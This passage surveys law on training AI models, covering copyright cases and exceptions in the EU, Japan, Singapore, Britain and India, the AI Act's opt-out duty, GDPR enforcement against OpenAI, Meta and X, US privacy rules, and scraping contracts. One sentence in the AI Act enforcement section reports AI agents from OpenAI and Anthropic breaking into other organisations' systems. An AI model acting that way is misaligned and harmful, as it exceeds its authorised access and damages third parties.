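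The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has its first chance to address this in *Like Company v. Google*. In July 2023, one of Like Company's Hungarian web portals reported that a singer, Kozsó, hoped to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and some public opposition, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company sued under a right that the directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

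A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered the training questions inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them anyway, and the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his view that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

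According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar would not let the permission cover bypassing technical protections or collecting from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. He accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out. He would also accept a sentence in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which is closer to the lower Hamburg court's suggestion than to the appeal court's result.

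Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) led with the part of the opinion on chatbot answers. Szpunar, the adviser, thinks a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's right if it bypassed a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts does not infringe that right. On training, the opinion favors Google because it would leave publishers their opt-out but not give them a general right to be paid.

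The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. Szpunar (2026) also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious because the facts are unclear and the consequences could be far-reaching. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, they could leave the issue of training for another case.

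### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

Even if training is lawful, the finished model may still infringe copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Users could get ChatGPT to produce the lyrics largely word for word with simple prompts.

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled mostly for GEMA. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction, even though the text exists only as a pattern spread across the parameters. It held that the mining exception covers copies made while assembling and analysing a dataset, but not copies that persist in the model, because these are no longer needed for analysis. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting its argument that users were responsible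 because they wrote the prompts. Freshfields notes criticism that the court took a shortcut in finding OpenAI liable. The judgment was at first instance and open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about a different kind of model. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which had trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION datasets that included millions of Getty's pictures. Getty claimed that the training infringed its copyright but dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

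Getty instead argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one because it neither stored nor reproduced Getty's pictures. This was so even though training the model in Britain might have infringed British copyright. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over generated images that carried its watermark, and received permission to appeal the ruling on the infringing copy.

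The evidence explains part of the difference. GEMA showed that the model could output lyrics nearly intact, while both sides in London agreed that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's pictures. The English approach still makes the place of training decisive for most of what a model learns. If a developer trains a model abroad and then imports it, the owner of a work that the model does not contain has no claim over the training. The Munich approach would also cover an imported model, but only for passages it has memorised, and a developer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from its data.

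### Permissive countries and undecided ones

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work in any way necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Data analysis is one of the listed examples, and the exception covers both research and business. The reasoning is that a work's value comes from people reading, watching or listening to it, so extracting only statistics from it takes nothing the owner could have sold.

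The article does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives as a likely example the copying of a database that its owner sells for analysis. The agency also thinks a developer who fine-tunes a model to reproduce one artist's expression may be acting partly for the purpose of enjoyment. These limits concern particular markets and outputs, and do not give owners a general right to refuse.

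Singapore's more detailed statute, the Copyright Act 2021, permits copying for "computational data analysis" (section 244), which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not bypass a paywall, and it may not knowingly use pirated copies except in narrow cases. It may share its copies only to verify results or for joint research. The statute gives publishers no right to opt out, and contract terms that exclude or restrict the exception are void, which gives developers unusual certainty.

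The United Kingdom allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government said it preferred a European-style exception that would let copyright holders opt out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan, and ministers later dropped that preference without choosing a replacement. Commercial developers who copy protected works in Britain still generally need permission.

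Under a compulsory licence, copyright owners cannot refuse the use of their work, but they are still paid for it. In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's government proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed and requiring them to pay royalties once they earned money from the model. A central body would collect a share of revenue, at rates set by a government-appointed committee, and distribute it to rightsholders. Developers would not need to find and bargain with every owner. Setting the rate and dividing the money would be difficult, since nobody can say precisely how much one article contributed to a model. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented from the proposal.

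| Law or proposal | Commercial training without permission | Can the owner refuse? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, Article 4 | allowed with lawful access | yes, with a valid reservation | only if the owner opts out and then sells a licence |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner | no general right | none |
| Singapore, section 244 | allowed with lawful access | no, not even by contract | none |
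| United Kingdom, current law | generally not allowed | yes, by withholding permission | whatever the parties agree |
| India, 2025 proposal | allowed with lawful access | no | royalty at a set rate |

An opt-out or a rule requiring permission can keep works out of training. The exceptions in Japan and Singapore largely prevent that, and India's proposal would make using the works a question of cost.

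### A model trained in Tokyo and sold in Germany

Suppose a German publisher puts chapters of its virology textbook on an open website and uses the site's robots.txt file to opt out of AI training. A developer in Tokyo copies the chapters onto servers there, trains a language model on them and sells access to customers in Germany.

Copyright is territorial, so Japanese law governs the copies made in Tokyo. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act probably permits them even if the publisher opted out in its robots.txt file, unless the publisher can show unreasonable harm to its interests. The same copying in Munich would have infringed copyright under German law.

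German law applies to what happens in Germany. The publisher can sue over an answer that gives a student in Berlin a recognisable page of the textbook, but not over one that explains in different words how a virus enters a cell, since nobody owns the facts. If the developer also copies the parameters to a data centre in Frankfurt, the publisher could rely on the Munich court's reasoning, but only for passages it can show the model has memorised. The developer can avoid this last claim by keeping the parameters in Tokyo and answering German customers from there.

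German copyright law therefore gives the publisher little remedy for the training itself, even though its opt-out was valid in Germany. Without a further rule, a developer could avoid the opt-outs of every European publisher by training abroad.

### The AI Act's copyright policy

The AI Act is meant to close this gap by regulating sales. Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. The developer in Tokyo would have to respect the German publisher's robots.txt file or stop selling its model in Europe.

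Lawyers disagree about whether the Act achieves this. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create duties. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law does not apply to copies made in Tokyo, so a developer training there could argue that its policy need not cover them. The better argument is that the duty does cover foreign training, because Article 53 specifically names the opt-outs. Most large models also come from outside Europe, so a duty that excluded foreign training would miss most of the companies it was written for.

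A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into specific commitments. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls, to keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers, and to obey robots.txt. Measure 1.3 also commits them to follow machine-readable protocols that standards organisations have adopted, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* explains. Signatories must also take steps against infringing outputs and name a contact for complaints. The crawling commitments apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it, but do not expressly cover datasets that someone else compiled earlier. This omission is important because many developers rely on such datasets.

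Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the EU AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories. Developers that did not sign the copyright chapter must still comply with the Act if they offer models in Europe, but they have to show in some other way that their copyright policies are adequate.

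The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, similar to Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, but the money would go to public budgets rather than to the publisher.

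Enforcement has so far centred on safety. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes how the new rules were tested when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, an issue unrelated to copyright. In remarks reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said that requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not mention training data.

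This order of priorities is understandable, since a model that breaks into computers is more urgent than a missed opt-out. But it leaves the most important legal question, how far the duty to respect opt-outs extends, untested. Companies can only guess at the answer until the AI Office acts against a developer for ignoring opt-outs in another country or a court interprets Article 53. The Office also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission describes as its first tool for the most advanced models, with formal powers in reserve. A developer might therefore change its crawling practices under pressure without outsiders learning of it.

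### Moving the training or keeping the market

Opponents of strict rules say they only move training to other countries. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, that restrictive countries give up the chance to build models that understand their own languages and cultures. Biga defends the European opt-out as a workable compromise but thinks it sacrifices some economic growth. The Getty case supports part of the opponents' argument, because Britain's strict law did not keep Getty's pictures out of Stability's model. Getty sued in London, but its claim over training failed for lack of evidence that any training had happened in Britain.

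Copyright law may not decide where companies train their models. If it did, Japan and Singapore, which have permissive laws, should have attracted many of the largest training runs. The biggest developers train mostly in the United States, even though how fair use applies to training remains unsettled there. They need chips, electricity, capital and engineers, which are much harder to move than data. A permissive law probably matters most to a company choosing between otherwise similar sites.

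Even a developer that moves its servers out of Europe has a reason to follow European rules everywhere if it wants European revenue, because pretraining a second model without the refused works would be expensive. The shared opt-out signal is some evidence of Europe's influence. The standards work behind it began partly in response to the European code, according to Cooper, and the signal lets a site refuse training wherever it takes place. However, the companies were also facing lawsuits and technical blocking by publishers in the United States, so Europe was only partly responsible.

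Some developers would rather give up part of the market. In 2024, Meta withheld image-processing models from the European Union, saying that regulation there was unpredictable. The Commission has even less leverage over a company that publishes its model's parameters for free and has no European office, assets or paying customers. The copyright duty also applies to such open models, but a fine is hard to collect, and Europeans may already have downloaded the files.

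Pressure through market access therefore works best on large companies with paying customers in Europe, which include several developers of the most capable models. Even with these companies, the result depends on what the rightsholder wants. A publisher may opt out to keep its work out of every model or to get a better price, and if it sells a licence, the German textbook still goes into the training set.

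## Privacy law and personal data in training sets

A publisher that licenses its archive for training cannot sign away the privacy rights of the people its articles describe, nor can the nurse do so for the two colleagues named in the blog post. In Europe these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawmakers wrote it with customer databases, advertising and official records in mind, and regulators have had to work out how it applies to models trained on much of the web.

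The GDPR reaches foreign developers more directly than copyright law does. It applies to a company with no European office if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU. A developer that trains in Tokyo can still argue that training is separate from selling the finished chatbot in Germany, but its position is weaker than it would be in a copyright case.

### Finding a legal ground

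Any large web crawl contains personal data, such as names, usernames, photographs and descriptions that fit only one person. The developer therefore needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR to process it. Consent is impractical because developers cannot contact everyone mentioned on billions of pages, and people may withdraw consent at any time. A contract with a user does not cover the other people the user writes about. Most developers rely instead on the legitimate interests ground, which allows processing without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the developer's interest.

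*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), is the fullest official account of how this ground applies to training. The Board brings together the national privacy regulators. Ireland's regulator asked for the opinion in September 2024, and the Board adopted it on 17 December. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Building a conversational assistant or detecting fraud can qualify. The Board notes in a footnote that breaching intellectual property law may make an interest unlawful, so a developer that ignored a valid copyright opt-out could also weaken its position under privacy law.

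The developer must then show that it needs the personal data. The data are unnecessary if it could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data. Regulators should also consider the amount of data and whether a less intrusive method would work as well. In principle, this requirement is the part of the GDPR most likely to limit how much training data developers use. But the developer of a general-purpose model can answer that nobody knows how to collect trillions of words of natural text without collecting facts about people.

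The last step is a balancing test, in which the developer weighs its interest against the effects on the people in the data. Location records, financial records and information about children weigh heavily. Much also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public forum may expect strangers to read the post but not expect a company to train on it, and the Board notes that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation.

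A developer that seems likely to fail the balancing test can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The Board suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and training on them so that people have time to object, and leaving out sites whose robots.txt files disallow crawlers. Replacing names takes little away from what a language model learns. For example, a model can learn the same grammar and facts about night shifts from a post about working them if the colleagues' names are invented.

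### Sensitive data, objections and erasure

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, which might include the nurse's account of her own back injury but not her remark that a colleague has depression. A crawler cannot tell these two kinds of statement apart at scale. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale training permanently unlawful. The Board's opinion did not cover sensitive data, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out.

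People also have a right to object when a developer relies on legitimate interests. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the developer must stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Some developers offer an unconditional opt-out instead, which the Board counts as a safeguard. An objection works best before training. Someone with a Facebook account can fill in a form, and Meta can find that person's posts. The nurse's colleagues have no account with the developer, may not know that the post exists, and would have to identify themselves to have their data removed.

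The right to erasure is even harder to apply after training. A developer can delete the post from its dataset, but the model has no record of the colleague to delete, because its parameters mix the post's influence with that of every other document. Retraining without the post would remove its influence but would be extremely expensive. Machine unlearning tries to achieve the same result more cheaply, while a filter only blocks certain answers. In 2024 an Austrian privacy group complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The group said OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, including accurate ones.

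### When a model counts as anonymous

These rights apply to the finished model only if it still contains personal data, and regulators had disagreed about whether models do. The Board rejected the claim that models are always anonymous because they hold only statistics. It reasoned that information can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the model was not designed to reveal it. This is close to the Munich court's view of song lyrics, but the Board's test covers information about a person regardless of wording.

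Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if each person in the training data faces an insignificant chance that someone could extract their data from the parameters or obtain it through prompts, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time, cost and available technology. A model that anyone can download needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

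The developer has to supply the evidence, which may include careful selection of sources, removal of personal data before training, or differential privacy, a technique that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result. It should also test the model against known methods of extracting training data, though the Board warns that passing shows resistance only to the attacks tried. If the documentation does not support the claim, a regulator may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. This standard is demanding for a model trained on the open web, since one memorised phone number could be enough to fail it.

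The Board also considered models whose original training was unlawful. If the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the regulator decides case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. A hospital that buys a chatbot therefore has some duty to ask how the developer trained it.

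If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its use. One objection is that this lets a developer take data unlawfully, remove the traces from the model and keep the abilities it gained. The Board's partial answer is that regulators can still act on the original training. They may fine the developer, order it to delete some or all of the dataset, or order it to delete the model itself if that is proportionate. Developers still have an incentive under privacy law to make sure that their models cannot reveal individuals, which they can do without making the models less capable at chemistry or programming.

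### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach* reports that the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI addressed several demands, including one about users' right to refuse the use of their data for training.

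The Garante continued its investigation and, in a decision dated 2 November 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying a legal basis, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). It also found that OpenAI had failed to inform people properly, check users' ages or report the breach. It ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period.

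A judge in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland's regulator (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator in cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then. The judge held that the case belonged to whichever regulator was competent when the final decision was made.

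The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so no court has decided whether the training had a legal basis, or whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from ChatGPT's launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. It also calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind, but the Garante fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. In practice, the judgment concentrates authority in Ireland, where most large American developers have their European headquarters. A company under investigation elsewhere can now move the case to Ireland by opening an office there before the decision.

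### X, Meta and the Cologne ruling

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has mostly obtained changes by negotiation, but it once sought a court order. In the summer of 2024, users of the social network X discovered that it was training its Grok models on their public posts unless they changed a setting. In August the Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used that power. X agreed to stop using posts taken from its European users' accounts between 7 May and 1 August, and on 4 September it made that commitment permanent. The Commission dropped the case and asked the Board for the opinion described above. In April 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on European posts was lawful.

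Meta had planned to start training on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users in June 2024. It paused at the Commission's request after campaigners filed complaints in eleven countries. In April 2025 it announced a new start date of 27 May, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. It excluded private messages and the accounts of people under 18.

A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, after only a preliminary review in urgent proceedings. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not reach its goal as effectively by less intrusive means. In balancing that interest against users' rights, it gave weight to the posts already being public, to users' ability to object or make their accounts private, and to Meta's removal of direct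 identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive information about third parties. But it thought that, for such untargeted collection, the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR would apply only once the person affected asked for removal, which is similar to how the ban is read for search engines.

This is a generous interpretation, because most of those third parties will never learn that they can request anything. But it is a workable way to apply a rule that would otherwise prohibit the entire practice. The ruling also favours companies that have their own users. Meta could notify people inside its apps and offer them a form. A developer that scrapes strangers' websites can do neither, so it might fail the same balancing test.

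### Brazil's suspension of Meta's training

Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR and, like it, recognises legitimate interests as a legal basis. On 2 July 2024 the country's regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian users' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD objected to Meta's legal basis, the poor information given to users, the awkward opt-out and the use of children's data. Meta complied and switched off some generative AI features in Brazil.

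The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, to simplify the objection form and open it to people without accounts, and to leave out minors' data for the time being. Much as in Ireland, the regulator delayed the training and changed its conditions, then allowed it to go ahead with most adults' posts.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to put this compromise into law as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the Union's digital rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests for the "development and operation" of an AI system. The proposal includes safeguards, among them an unconditional right to opt out. It also adds an exception for sensitive data that remain in a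 dataset because removing them would take disproportionate effort. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* criticises the proposal for letting member states still require consent, which would produce different rules in different countries.

The EU's privacy authorities thought the new article unnecessary. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, noted that Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests as a legal basis in some cases. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the article. Member states therefore rejected it at first, but they had changed their position six months later.

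On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a common position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the same day. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new provision in it, now numbered 88bis, that would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if their presence was incidental. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The second option would legally recognize output filters as a substitute for removing what a model has learned.

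The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council refused. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states had opposed the change since February. But Cornelißen notes that part of it returns in a separate article on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which codes replace names and someone else holds the key. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. A developer could then buy coded medical records and train on them largely outside the GDPR, if it could not reverse the coding.

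Critics such as noyb, the Austrian privacy group that brought the complaint about the wrong birth date, see a much larger change. Its *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" that would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including decades-old posts and data about people who never used the company's products. The group is right that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. As Cornelißen describes the text, it refers to the ordinary right to object, which requires personal reasons, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional right. The claim of automatic lawfulness goes too far, because the legal ground the article invokes includes a balancing test that would still apply. However, a regulator would find it harder to rule against a developer once the statute named AI training as a legitimate interest.

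Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb says that it passed with German support. Germany reportedly complained about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may have opposed the package without opposing the article on AI.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate with the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, wrote that the groups in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October.

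### Why American law reaches less

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Federal laws cover particular holders of data, such as hospitals, banks, schools and online services for young children. A hospital may not simply hand its patients' records to an AI developer, but the hospital rules don't cover a diagnosis that a patient shares in a public blog post. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their data, and in a few cases it has ordered them to delete models.

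About twenty states have broader laws, and these generally exempt publicly available information. California's statute excludes information from government records and widely distributed media, as well as information that a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public, so it doesn't cover most of a web crawl. The nurse's post about her own shift would be exempt. Her colleagues, who published nothing, have a somewhat better argument, but they would have to show that the exemption for widely distributed media doesn't apply.

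The exemption partly reflects the First Amendment. American courts treat gathering and repeating public facts as closely related to speech, so a state law giving people control over true, published statements about themselves would face a constitutional challenge. European law treats data protection as a fundamental right that continues to apply after information becomes public.

There are exceptions. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face or voice prints, and residents can sue. They used the law against Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from billions of photographs on public websites. In California, an amendment in effect since January 2025 states that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. The European Board also holds that a model can contain personal data. But California still exempts public information,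 so the amendment matters mainly for models trained on private records such as customer chats.

### Bulk data and national security

A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 limits transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people linked to them. The rule implements a 2024 presidential order, which warned that these countries could use the data for espionage and blackmail and to develop AI. Unlike most rules on personal data, it was adopted partly because of what foreign developers could build with the data.

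The rule applies once a company's transactions over twelve months involve data about more than a set number of people.

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
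| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule prohibits companies from selling such data to a covered buyer. It also prohibits them from employing covered staff or suppliers who can see genomes or other large-scale molecular data. Companies may employ covered staff or suppliers who can see the other types of data if they follow federal security requirements. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, and the people described cannot waive it by consenting to a sale. By contrast, the GDPR's privacy rules do not restrict the use of truly anonymous data, and they can permit otherwise prohibited processing if the person explicitly consents.

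In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a company from one of the listed countries trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data and licenses it to its parent. If the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the data, the rule treats the subsidiary as selling the data. A chatbot that had learned from the same records but could not reveal them would fall outside that example, even if it were very good at interpreting genomes. The rule excludes data that are lawfully public, so it does little to restrict the web text on which Chinese developers train general models. It could matter more for specialised models in medicine and human genetics, which depend on records that are not on the web.

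### What changed in practice

Privacy law has delayed some products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the European Union in July 2023, after answering the Irish regulator's questions and about four months after the American and British launch. Meta released its assistant in Europe in March 2025, a year and a half after its American release. These delays mostly affected where people could use a model, while the companies continued to train and sell their models elsewhere.

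Some users' data stayed out of training for longer. LinkedIn began training on its members' data in 2024 but excluded members in the European Union until November 2025. X gave up training on about twelve weeks of European posts. Meta still excludes private messages and data from minors and people who have objected. Developers also filter out some personal information before training. OpenAI, for example, said in 2023 that it removed such information where feasible. It is hard to know how much of this filtering is due to the law, since developers in any country have a commercial reason to keep chatbots from revealing people's home addresses.

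Neither Meta nor X has published a comparison of models trained with and without the European posts, but the effect on general ability was probably small. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than six months after X's permanent commitment, and it was among the strongest models of its time, though xAI was also rapidly increasing its computing power, which could have offset any loss from the missing posts. Twelve weeks of posts from one region are a small part of such a model's training data, and much of what it could learn from them about grammar, reasoning and general facts also appears elsewhere.

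When Meta paused in 2024, it said that without local information it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", meaning a model that would understand European languages, humour and current events less well. A lasting exclusion of that information could plausibly have this effect, particularly for smaller languages with little other text online, but it would not make the model worse at mathematics or programming.

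Privacy law applies most strongly to unpublished records that describe individuals in detail, such as scans, genomes and hospital notes. Withholding these records from training could limit how well a model diagnoses disease or predicts it from genes. Privacy law hardly applies to a paper about how a virus spreads, where the only personal data may be the authors' names.

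## Contracts, terms of service and licences

A contract can restrict the use of material that neither copyright nor privacy law protects. For example, a journal's website might carry a table of how quickly different viruses mutate. Nobody owns the numbers and they don't describe any person, but the site's terms can forbid visitors to download them in bulk or train a model on them. The journal can enforce those terms only against someone who has accepted them, and American courts disagree about how far copyright law limits that enforcement.

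### How a crawler comes to accept terms

American courts generally look for notice of the terms and some act that shows agreement. Both are usually present when someone clicks "I agree" while opening an account. Both are often missing when the site only links to its terms at the bottom of a page, because people can use the site without seeing the link. Companies are easier to bind than casual visitors, since a letter from the site's lawyers is enough to give them notice.

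A company that uses a program to collect data can be bound by a website's terms, even though the program itself cannot agree to them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used software to query a public database of website owners every day. Each reply came with terms restricting use of the results, and Verio admitted that it knew them. The federal appeals court in New York held that a company accepts such terms if it knows them and keeps taking the benefit, even if it never clicks a button. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) also cites a Canadian ruling that a company cannot avoid liability by automating its visits.

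Whether a site can enforce its terms against a scraper depends largely on whether the scraper was logged in. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data because Meta's terms applied to people using their accounts, and Meta had evidence only of Bright Data collecting public pages while logged out. The same judge had earlier ruled against hiQ, a data analytics firm that scraped LinkedIn profiles, because hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment to end the case. A site can therefore strengthen its legal position by moving material behind a login, but search engines and readers without accounts then lose access too.

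Even a clear agreement binds only the parties to it, so it does not bind a developer that takes the journal's table from Common Crawl. If a subscriber breaks the terms by posting the table elsewhere, the journal can sue the subscriber but generally has no contract claim against strangers who copy the new page. This gap is large for web text because many sites and archives duplicate it.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

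Contract law is state law, so a federal statute can displace it, which is called preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

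Appeals courts disagree about whether a promise is such an element. In 1996 the court in Chicago enforced a software licence that barred a buyer from reselling a telephone directory database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. In 2022 the court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court thought the claim was essentially about copying.

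The social network X sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. X's users own the copyright in what they write and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X could not sue for infringement and relied on its terms of service instead. In May 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided the Anthropic book case, dismissed the suit. He held that enforcing X's terms would conflict with the Copyright Act by letting X exclude people from works that belong to its users, block copying that fair use allows, and control facts that Congress left free for anyone to use. In his view, X was trying to set up a private copyright system. He also found that X had not shown any harm to its servers, though he later let it try again on that point.

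Reddit also has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, but it has done better so far. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped the site to train Claude and had visited it more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit claimed breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It did not claim copyright infringement, which would have let Anthropic rely on fair use. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* said of Reddit's strategy that "State law gives them more levers to protect their data."

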